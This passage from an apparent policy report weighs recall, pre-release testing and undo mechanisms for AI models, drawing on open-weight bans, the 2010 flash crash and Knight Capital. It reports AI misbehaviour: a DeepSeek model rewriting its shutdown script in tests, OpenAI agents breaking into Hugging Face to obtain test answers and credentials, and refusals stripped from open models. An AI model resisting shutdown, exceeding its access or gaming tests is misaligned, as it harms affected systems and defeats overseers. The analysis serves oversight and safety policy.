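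Governments can still make a published model harder to get. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a US ban could reach Hugging Face, where developers post their weights, and the large cloud companies that many people would need to run them. Khawam (2026) likewise thinks in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Under EU law, such restrictions would count as a withdrawal but not a recall.

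MacCarthy quotes the opposite view from the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world within minutes and that a ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. Both views may be right, because they concern different users. If a ban ended 90 per cent of a model's use, but the remaining 10 per cent had been causing half of the harm, the ban would prevent only half of the harm. A ban would work better against a fault that hurts ordinary users, such as GPT-4o's flattery, than against deliberate misuse.

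### How soon open models catch up

Even a complete recall of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, protects people from a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by taking an open model's score on a common index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

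The gap is wider in hacking, where a recall might matter most. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry reached a similar figure for a newer open model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

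The gap may now be growing again. In November, Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, because their developers are losing access to advanced chips and American companies are making distillation harder.

In a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between an ability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones. Officials can use closed models to see what open ones will probably be able to do later, and write rules in the meantime. NTIA warned that restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model, since the ability may be impossible to remove afterwards. A gap of three to seven months gives a regulator less time than the four years the FDA needed to withdraw Makena.

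### The case for stricter tests before publication

If nobody can recall published weights, their developer is in the position of Arrow and Fisher's planner, who cannot turn developed land back into wilderness. Özcan and colleagues, at a Brussels think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, conclude that developers should publish a model's weights only after showing that it is safe enough. They oppose a general ban and propose tiers:

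- Most models could stay open, and developers would not have to withdraw those they have already published.
- Developers could offer a model that exceeds a set danger threshold, but has clear scientific value, to verified researchers only. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already restrict access in this way.
- Researchers who don't need the weights could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that lets them run experiments without downloading it.
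- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology. Özcan and colleagues show why common thresholds matter by comparing two models from May 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a possible aid to people making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That month, the Chinese developer DeepSeek updated its open model R1 with few restrictions, and R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so the comparison shows that companies apply different standards but doesn't show that R1 was dangerous.

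Verified access is still a compromise, because the developer cannot switch off the copies of the weights that approved researchers download. But a regulator would know who those researchers are.

Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, concedes in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. A British test could not stop a foreign company from publishing its weights. To address this, MacCarthy proposes cooperation, especially between the United States and China, on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

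### Benefits and extra risk

Restricting open weights would sacrifice several benefits. AISI notes that users can run such models privately, adapt them and rely on a version that no company will change or discontinue. The people who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o could have kept using it if its weights had been open. Open weights also make some safety research possible, including part of AISI's own, and the models are often cheap. One of AISI's long simulated cyberattacks cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's closed models and an estimated $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should develop safer ones or lose this field to China.

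A second reply is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. Refusing to publish an open model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. NTIA applied this standard in 2024 and found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but also too little to rule out restrictions on future models. It reached that finding before models had most of the abilities that now worry officials.

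A closed model with the same abilities is a poor baseline for judging the risk an open model adds, because the closed model's developer can filter requests, ban users and withdraw it. A rule that lets every developer match or slightly exceed the strongest open model would also let the danger keep growing, even if each release added only a little.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that the greater danger comes from the strongest models inside the leading laboratories, which might be used to build ever more powerful successors. The author works for a company that serves open models, but the point about where the strongest models are is sound. It is a good reason to regulate those laboratories, and no reason to exempt a published model that could help someone make a weapon.

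### Testing without the safeguards

The most awkward objection is that tests of open models prove nothing. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests so that it passes, but someone can then download it and remove the refusals, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy describes an example from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and got an answer.

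MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safety features from closed models, by distilling them or training them further, and that nobody concludes from this that developers should leave such features out. That is a fair defence of the safeguards but not of the test, which would still be run on a different model from the one a criminal would use.

A better answer is to test the model without its safeguards. DeepSeek adopted this approach in a policy published on 3 December 2026, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. Before publishing weights, the company will test the model without the filters of its online service, because people who download it won't have those filters. In a recent test by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without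 the filters and 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

A tester who wants to know the worst a published model can do should remove its filters, try to train away its refusals, and try to improve its dangerous skills. The refusals a model learned in training are part of its weights, and AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse them easily. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. It did not try to improve the dangerous skills of the open models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated those models slightly as a result. Even a thorough test will become outdated, because people will find better ways to use the weights after the developer has lost the power to withdraw them.

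### One model under different rules

DeepSeek's policy also requires a second approval before the company publishes the weights of a model that has passed review for its website. The conditions depend on how the model compares with others in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| The model's ability in an area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
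|---|---|
| Below the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
| Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, a test without filters, and approval by its ethics committee |
| Equal to or above the leading closed models | The same committee's approval, and documented evidence of a safety margin below the red lines |

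The first row applies the marginal-risk argument. It covers only models weaker than those already openly available, so DeepSeek cannot use it to release a stronger one. If another company released a stronger open model, more of DeepSeek's models would qualify for the easy route.

The policy is voluntary, relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits, and does not commit DeepSeek to publishing its full safety analysis, but it is still a considerable change. An October analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, found published safety tests for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

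The worked example supports DeepSeek's distinction. With a monthly harm of 100, the test that catches half of all unsafe models adds only 10 to the value of release if the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it within two months. If the developer publishes the weights, the same test raises the value of release from −24 to 96. If the delay from testing reduces the value of release by 18, a regulator could reasonably skip the test for the hosted version but should insist on it for the published one.

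The United States has apparently done the reverse. MacCarthy reports that the country's voluntary review of new models, whose details remain secret, seems to leave out open-weight models. If so, the government is checking the models it could most easily switch off but not the ones it couldn't.

A developer could also host a model first and publish the weights later. In the worked example, if two months of hosting revealed every unsafe model and the developer published only the safe ones, the release would be worth 196. If hosting revealed only half of the unsafe models, the release would be worth 86, because the other half would do harm for the full two years. Hosting is likely to miss some of the worst cases, since the developer's filters block the requests that would expose them. A regulator that accepts hosting as evidence should therefore also require a test without safeguards before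 the developer publishes the weights.

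## Automated trading: undoing trades and checking orders in advance

Recalling every copy of a model does not undo what it has already done. Stock exchanges, however, can cancel completed trades. They have also dealt with fast automated systems for longer than almost anyone else. By 2010 a trading program could send more than 1,000 orders a second, and American regulators had to decide how much to control before an order reached the market and how much to correct afterwards.

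### Cancelling a trade

When an exchange cancels, or "breaks", a trade, the buyer gets the money back and the seller gets the shares back. Exchanges do this for "clearly erroneous" trades, which usually come from a typing mistake or a computer fault. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, illustrated why speed matters with a stock that last traded at $20. A fault at one firm produces trades above $50 on several exchanges, and other firms' programs follow the price up.

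Each exchange used to have its own rules for cancelling trades, and some left the decision largely to officials' judgement. Errors became more common in the volatile markets of autumn 2008. The SEC (2009) then approved common rules for ten exchanges, which took effect that October. An exchange could consider cancelling a trade only if its price differed from the last sale by more than 10 per cent for stocks under $25, 5 per cent for those between $25 and $50, and 3 per cent for those above $50. It generally had to start its review within 30 minutes of the trade and finish within another 30.

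### The crash of 6 May 2010

Seven months later, share prices collapsed and recovered in about 20 minutes. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro (2010), described the events to senators in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. At 2.42 p.m. the Dow Jones index of large American companies was already down 3.9 per cent for the day. It lost another 5.5 per cent in the next five minutes, then regained nearly all of that in a minute and a half.

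Some individual stocks fell much further. One opened above $40, traded at a cent, and closed above $40. Many sell orders had no minimum price. When ordinary buyers withdrew, these orders were matched with "stub quotes", offers to buy at a token price that dealers post to meet a duty to quote and never expect to honour. Schapiro noted that a human trader would probably have stopped such a sale, but the programs followed their instructions. The exchanges had circuit breakers that halt the whole market after a large fall, but the market did not fall quite far enough to trigger them.

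After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m. at a price at least 60 per cent away from the last price before 2.40. This covered 326 securities. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades and let many more at badly depressed prices stand.

The exchanges improvised the 60 per cent threshold. The 2009 rules set minimum percentages but let exchanges choose a higher one, and according to one exchange, BATS, choosing it delayed the announcement. The threshold had arbitrary effects on trades near it. If a stock had been at $40, an investor who sold at $16 got the shares back, while one who sold at $17 lost $23 a share.

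Cancelling also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Schapiro pointed out that those who bought during the panic had risked a market collapse and then lost their reward. Others had bought and resold the same stock. If a trader bought a share at $15 and sold it at $20, the exchanges would cancel the purchase but let the sale stand. The trader would then have to buy another share at about $40 to deliver to the buyer, turning a $5 gain into a $20 loss.

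The exchanges did all this within hours, without knowing what had caused the crash. The staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, did not publish their final account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), until 30 September. A regulator can sometimes reverse a failure long before it can explain it, if it has a simple test for what to reverse.

### Automatic pauses and a narrower power to cancel

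On 10 June 2010 the SEC approved an automatic pause for individual stocks. If the price of a stock in the S&P 500 index moved 10 per cent within five minutes, every exchange would stop trading it for five minutes, without anyone having to decide that something was wrong. The pause would give buyers and sellers time to find a sensible price. In September the SEC (2010) extended it to about 1,000 companies and some funds.

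On the same day, the SEC approved new rules for cancelling trades that took away most of the exchanges' discretion. Its order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), distinguished three main situations.

| Situation | Starting point for the comparison | Exchanges cancel trades at least this far away |
|---|---|---|
| A stock has set off an automatic pause | The price that set off the pause | 10%, 5% or 3%, depending on the stock's price |
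| 5 to 19 stocks go wrong together, without pauses | Usually the last sale before the trouble | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks go wrong together, without pauses | The last sale, or a price from a moment the exchanges choose | 30% |

Exchanges could still depart from the percentages if their own systems malfunctioned, but not if a trading firm's systems did. This provision attracted little attention in 2010.

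Several firms told the SEC that cancelling trades was the wrong remedy. Four of them, including the fund manager BlackRock and the trading firms GETCO and Knight Capital, wanted exchanges to let bad trades stand and correct the price, so that nobody would unexpectedly lose one side of a balanced position. Knight also preferred general principles to fixed percentages. Others wanted to prevent bad trades, as did GETCO, which recommended limits like those in futures markets, where nobody can trade outside a set price range. It predicted that these limits would "virtually eliminate clearly erroneous trades". The SEC replied that it would consider more fundamental changes later, and that clearer cancellation rules should not wait for them.

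### The Market Access Rule

In January 2010, more than three months before the crash, the SEC proposed the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which covers checking orders before they trade. It adopted the rule that November.

Only brokers can send orders to an exchange, and each order carries a broker's identifier. Some brokers lent their identifiers to hedge funds and other customers, whose orders went straight to the exchange. In the riskiest version, called "naked access", nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The broker was legally responsible for all of these orders but might not know about them.

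The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example of what a faulty trading program could do. A program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, sends $6 million of orders every second. If people took two minutes to notice the fault, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. An automatic limit of $30 million would stop the program after five seconds, whether or not anybody had noticed. Such a limit caps the interim harm without shortening the time people need to respond.

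The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would put the customer or the broker over a preset limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks directly, so it cannot simply accept a customer's assurance. One commenter proposed counting only completed trades and blocking further orders once those trades passed the limit. The SEC refused because a fast program could build up a huge exposure before the count caught up. It did let brokers count orders at less than full value if they were unlikely to lead to a trade.

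Each broker chooses its own limits to suit its business, reviews them at least once a year, and has its chief executive certify that they comply. The SEC did not set the limits or ask to see anyone's trading program. It expected the checks to lead to "fewer broken trades". It therefore saw advance checks as a way to rely less on cancelling trades, and within the same three months it tightened the checks and narrowed the scope for cancelling.

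### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The rule's first major test came a year after it took effect, at Knight, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

Knight had written new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code replaced an old function called Power Peg and reused the on-off flag that had activated it. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. Power Peg needed a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. In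 late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the installation.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked properly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. It turned 212 customer orders into millions. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

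From 8.01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The screen that staff were watching did not display the limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

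Then Knight tried a rollback. Its engineers, working on the live system without written guidance on when to disconnect it, removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That brought Power Peg back there too, and the flood of orders grew. While OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o restored a version with a milder form of the fault it was meant to fix, Knight's restored a version far worse than the one it replaced, because nobody had tested it for that day's conditions.

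Knight mostly failed to do what the Market Access Rule already required. Its compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not look for similar ones. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is not the certification the rule requires. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the eighth server could have prevented the episode.

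Knight settled for $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called the first enforcement action under the rule. The rule left firms to judge their own safeguards, and the first case came only after one of them had nearly destroyed itself. A supervisor who had sent a burst of false orders through a test copy of Knight's router would probably have found the gap. The case is therefore good evidence for checking that automatic limits work, but it does little to show that firms shouldn't have them.

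### Why Knight had to keep its trades

The exchanges had cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the 2010 crash, so Knight might have hoped its trades would be cancelled too. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Daily Maverick reported that the exchange cancelled only trades at least 30 per cent away from the opening price. That matches the threshold the SEC had approved in 2010 for events involving 20 or more stocks.

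Few of Knight's trades came near that threshold. The SEC linked Knight's orders to price moves of more than 5 per cent in 75 of the 154 stocks, and more than 10 per cent in 37. Most of the trades were mistaken because of their number rather than their price, and each one alone looked like an ordinary purchase or sale to the other party.

The power to cancel trades was never meant for such cases. In its 2010 order the SEC explained that exchanges had traditionally broken a trade only when its price was so far off that the parties "should have been on notice". Cancelling Knight's trades as well would have moved much of its loss onto people who had dealt with it in good faith, and given other firms less reason to spend money on their own controls. Knight bore the loss itself, and on 6 August investors rescued it with $400 million. Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged that without this money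 its ability to continue would have been in doubt.

Schapiro was satisfied with how the rules had worked. In a statement included in the law firm CMS's *SEC* (2012), she called the event unacceptable but said that the new circuit breakers had limited its impact and that the exchanges had clear rules on which trades they could break. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that she had no concrete plan to change the cancellation rules. The commission focused on prevention and, according to *How the Knight Algo-Glitch Might Impact You* (2012), sped up work on rules requiring exchanges to maintain the capacity and integrity of their systems.

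### Price limits

The 2010 pause began only after a stock had moved 10 per cent, and more bad trades could go through before every exchange had stopped trading it. In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing the pause with the kind of limit that GETCO had recommended, under a plan that the SEC had approved two months before Knight's failure.

Under this system, called limit up-limit down, computers continually calculate a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either way. Exchanges may not carry out trades outside it. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. A $40 stock therefore cannot sell for a cent, so nobody has to decide whether to cancel such a trade.

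Only a cap on Knight's own orders would have stopped it early. Price bands alone would not have been enough, because in about half of its stocks the price did not move far enough to reach a 5 per cent limit. But a cap on each broker's exposure would not have prevented the 2010 crash if, as Schapiro's early findings suggested, many firms were withdrawing or selling within their own limits. Regulators needed both controls, and kept the power to cancel trades that got past them.

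### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

The SEC kept its pre-trade requirements even though it also had powers to act after a trade, and it strengthened automatic controls in the same years that it improved the rules for undoing trades. The 2010 crash gave it a reason to do both, so this history does not prove that one kind of control calls for the other. But it does show a middle course between approving every program and waiting for failures. A regulator can require automatic limits on trading without approving each program.

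Share trades are unusually easy to undo. In 2010, every trade left a record, every order had a broker who answered for it, and the exchanges had authority over both sides. They could agree on one rule in an evening and apply it everywhere, even though trading was spread across many exchanges. *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010) explains that Congress wanted these exchanges to compete and to be linked by technology. The SEC was still planning a consolidated audit trail, because the exchanges kept different data and putting together what had happened took weeks.

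Trades were also easier to undo because American share trades then took three days to settle, so an exchange that acted the same evening could cancel them before the money and shares had changed hands. A trading firm's exposure is measured in dollars, so a broker can set a numerical limit and a computer can enforce it.

An AI agent that works across the internet has few of these advantages. When an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal, the portal's owner did not learn of it for months, and no body had authority over both the company and the portal. Nobody can cancel the reading of a medical record. Some harms from agents resemble bad trades, and a bank or shop could reverse a mistaken transfer or an unwanted order in much the same way. For other harms, regulators would have only checks made in advance, like those exchanges use, and they would first have to decide what to count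 toward an agent's limit.

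## AI agents that act faster than anyone can correct them

An AI agent may send emails, change files, spend money and log in to other companies' systems within a few minutes. Agents cast the most doubt on the last two of the five premises behind lighter rules at release, which are that correction is quick and that the harm done in the meantime is small or repairable.

### Fast compared with what

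A system acts at machine speed if most of the harm it could do falls within the correction lag. The definition compares the speed of the system with the speed of whoever would have to stop it. Suppose that harm builds up at a steady rate, and let *D* be the time the system would need to do all the harm it could. With a lag of *L*, the share of the harm that correction can prevent is

1 − *L*/*D*,

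or nothing at all if *L* is longer than *D*. The system acts at machine speed when *L* is more than half of *D*.

The unsafe model in the worked example would take 24 months to do its 2,400 units of harm, so a regulator that withdraws it after two months prevents 92 per cent of the harm. An agent that could do the same harm in two days would finish long before the regulator acted, but an automatic stop that cut it off after an hour would prevent 98 per cent.

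*D* also depends on what people let the system do. The same model may take months to do serious harm as a homework helper but only minutes as an agent with access to a company's bank account. Laws that sort models by the computing power used to train them therefore leave out much of what determines whether a recall would come in time.

*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites two security firms: CrowdStrike, which documented an intruder moving between computers in 27 seconds, and Mandiant, which recorded a handover in 22 seconds. It argues that a person cannot notice, evaluate, escalate and act in so short a time, and calls this "an architectural impossibility". That is true of a single step, but a whole attack can take days, which gives people time to intervene if they are watching.

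### The Hugging Face intrusion in dates

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by the intruding agents from 9 to 13 July 2026, an average of about 3,520 a day. The pace varied, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for 11 July alone. OpenAI did not discover that the agents were its own until 20 July. At the average pace, agents would take about 52,800 actions during a 15-day reporting window like California's.

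The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a power to recall deployed models did not apply to it. OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, but recalling the public version would not have stopped the copies running in OpenAI's tests.

The correction lag is the time it takes to notice a failure, trace it to a model, decide to stop the model, and stop it. Cleanup comes afterwards and determines how much of the harm done in the meantime is permanent. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its accompanying technical report, and Hugging Face's own disclosure.

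| Part | What happened | What a law can require |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Monitoring of agents, in tests as well as in products |
| Tracing | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Identification of agents, preserved logs |
| Deciding | After the June alert, staff advised that the test did not have to stop; on 19 July OpenAI began stopping tests the same day | A named person with the power to stop, and a rule for doubtful cases |
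| Stopping | OpenAI had shut down the model family by 23 July, then found one more version running on 29 July | A list of every running copy, and rehearsals |
| Cleaning up | Hugging Face rebuilt machines and replaced credentials | Undo functions, notice to victims, compensation |

The agents' logged activity at Hugging Face ended six days before the 19 July alert, so nothing OpenAI did after the alert could have prevented it. Hugging Face had found and removed the intruders itself.

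### Which delays a law can shorten

A duty to monitor agents would shorten the lag more than a reporting deadline, which starts only once somebody has noticed a failure. OpenAI had software that searched its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and ran it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI has since improved the software using what it learned from the incident. Other organisations monitor their agents even less. A survey cited in *Governing at Machine Speed* found that organisations reported 82 per cent confidence in their governance of agents, but actively monitored only 47.1 per cent of their deployed agents.

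Warnings are of little use if nobody acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. After the June alert, the staff on duty linked the activity to a particular test but let it run. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At July's average pace, agents would take about 73 actions in that time. A law could impose the same default, requiring responders to pause the activity when they are unsure.

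The law can also slow the decision to stop an agent. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that an incident has occurred, before ordering a shutdown. These steps are sensible for an order that could cut off millions of users, but they will rarely be the quickest way to stop an agent. The EU's "stop" button has the opposite weakness because, as Perez points out, the AI Act does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what follows if the halt fails or comes too late. Authority is often just as unclear inside companies. A 2026 report by the audit firm Schellman found that 42 per cent of organisations place authority over AI with one role, typically the chief information officer, who often cannot halt a deployment.

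Tracing the intrusion took four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and succeeded partly by luck. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found some stolen credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its intruder had used them, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. With an agent identifier, they might have realised this sooner.

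Safety filters on other companies' models also hindered the response. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigators first gave the intruder's logs to leading commercial models, which blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. A design restriction that makes one model safer can therefore lengthen the correction lag for another. A regulator that requires such filters could also require developers to exempt verified incident responders quickly.

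OpenAI had more control over stopping the model than over any other part of the response, but it still took nine days to find the last running version. A developer that keeps a list of every copy, including experimental ones, should be able to find them faster. The Kill Switch Act would help because it would require a company to confirm that it had carried out an order, and the department would then check through an audit or inspection.

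### Why correction still deserves some credit

A count of actions is a poor measure of damage. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and that the agents ran potentially destructive commands as dry runs, which show what a command would do without doing it. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents reached was a set of test answers in five datasets. Knight's router made 4 million trades in causing its loss, but a single mistaken payment could lose as much. The figure of 52,800 actions therefore measures how much opportunity a reporting window gives an agent, and nobody can estimate the harm from it without knowing what the actions are.

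The damage was small largely because the agents were trying to get test answers. They had also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, and an intruder trying to cause damage would have had just as many days to use them. The outcome is therefore weak evidence that the harm done before anyone intervenes will stay small next time.

Defenders of recall can also point out that a developer can stop a hosted model for everyone within hours, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Makers of cars and pacemakers have no comparable power. But a fast shutdown shortens only the part of the lag spent stopping the model, and in July the longer delays came before that.

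Rules that apply before release can also fail. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that language models behave too unpredictably for a fixed set of tests to cover everything they might do. The Hugging Face case is an even harder problem for supporters of testing, because the harm came from a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in a closed environment that it had tested and approved itself. A law that required more such tests without regulating how developers run them could have made an intrusion more likely.

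OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack the company's infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The tests had left these out to reveal the models' full ability. This supports the view that deployed products are safer than the July events suggest, if the finding holds outside OpenAI's own experiment. It does not show that a published model is safer, because its users can leave out the same protections.

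Finally, many harms build up slowly, such as those from a chatbot that flatters people. In these cases *D* is long, so a correction after a few weeks still prevents most of the harm. Regulating every chatbot as strictly as an agent with a bank account would give up useful experience for very little safety.

### Undoing what an agent has done

The other way to save the fifth premise is to make the interim harm repairable. Patil and colleagues observe that people find it hard to check code before it runs but much easier to judge the result. They therefore suggest letting the agent act, then checking the outcome and reversing it if it is wrong. Their software, GoEx, gives each action an undo function where possible. This approach applies the argument for lighter release rules to individual actions.

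Undoing an agent's action requires a saved copy of the earlier state and enough access to restore it. Someone who controls a database has both, but an agent that works through an e-mail service may not, so GoEx's designers suggest that it copy each message before deleting it. Saving many earlier states takes memory and computing power, so they propose grouping actions and saving the state only at intervals.

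For actions that cannot be undone, Patil and colleagues fall back on "damage confinement". The user decides in advance how much risk to accept, and the software restricts the agent accordingly, for example by letting it read e-mails but not send them. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse to give an agent access to a bank account. Even a system designed to correct actions afterward therefore needs limits set in advance on the actions it cannot correct.

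*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a task's "reversibility ratio", a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the task could be undone. The ratio depends on the agent's tools and is known before the task starts. A regulator could use it to decide which tasks need stricter rules, but would also have to consider how much harm the irreversible steps could do, because a task with 99 harmless steps and one transfer of a company's savings would look safe on a simple count of steps.

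Undo functions for AI agents are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep running and remembering, and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, counting three different operations as rollback. Tools such as those reviewed in *AgentRewind* (2026) mostly restore an agent's own files and running programs. Widely used tests of agents check whether an action was correct, not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. *UndoBench* (2026) has begun to score recovery separately from task success.

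Some harms are hard to undo, however good the software is. An agent can delete a message it posted in a workplace chat, but people who read it will remember it, and nobody can recall an e-mail after some time has passed. When an agent copies data, the original stays where it was, so there is nothing to restore. Hugging Face could make stolen passwords useless by replacing them, but a stolen customer list stays useful to whoever has it.

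Money is easier to get back, within limits. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that banks already void fraudulent payments and that American law lets cardholders dispute them. They add that businesses may resist a wider right to reverse transactions, because online shops could not forecast demand if customers' agents cancelled orders at unpredictable rates, and somebody would have to check each request. If the recipient has already spent the money, the bank or the victim bears the loss.

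A delay can turn a final payment into a reversible one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on a market, to give people and other systems time to respond. Suppose that an agent makes wrong payments at a rate *h*, that somebody stops it after a lag *L*, and that each payment becomes final only after a waiting period *W*. If *L* is longer than *W*, the permanent loss is

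*h*(*L* − *W*),

and otherwise there is none. At €1 million an hour and a lag of ten hours, the loss without a delay is €10 million. With an eight-hour wait it is €2 million. Every correct payment has to wait eight hours too, so a company that shortens its lag can also offer its customers faster payments.

People may be less careful when mistakes are easy to undo. Chan and colleagues warn that developers would have less reason to supervise their agents, and users less reason to watch them, if someone else bore the cost of reversing mistakes. They suggest offering rollbacks through insurance, with users paying premiums or part of the loss. Recall powers raise the same concern on a larger scale, but it can arise even without a regulator.

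Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tried to identify dangerous actions in advance. They sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes by how far their effects can be undone, and wrote software that asks for approval before hard-to-undo actions. Across 2,158 recorded runs, the software would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs where they could link such an action to a successful attack. A simpler rule, which only separated tools that read from tools that make changes, would have stopped it in 18. The extra protection added nine requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs.

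Twenty-nine attacks are too few to prove much, and the classes are unsettled. The labels that came with the tools differed from the researchers' labels for 118 of 481 tools. When one reviewer, with an AI's help, approved ratings for 148 tools, only 75 matched. A law could not require approval for irreversible actions until there was agreement on which actions are irreversible.

### Duties that have to exist before the emergency

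Many of the measures that shorten the lag or limit harm during it must be in place before an agent starts work. Six duties cover most of them.

| Duty before release | What it improves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preset limits | Caps the interim harm | Blocks some large but legitimate tasks |
| Automatic stops | Noticing and deciding | False alarms |
| Staged release | Keeps early failures small | Delay |
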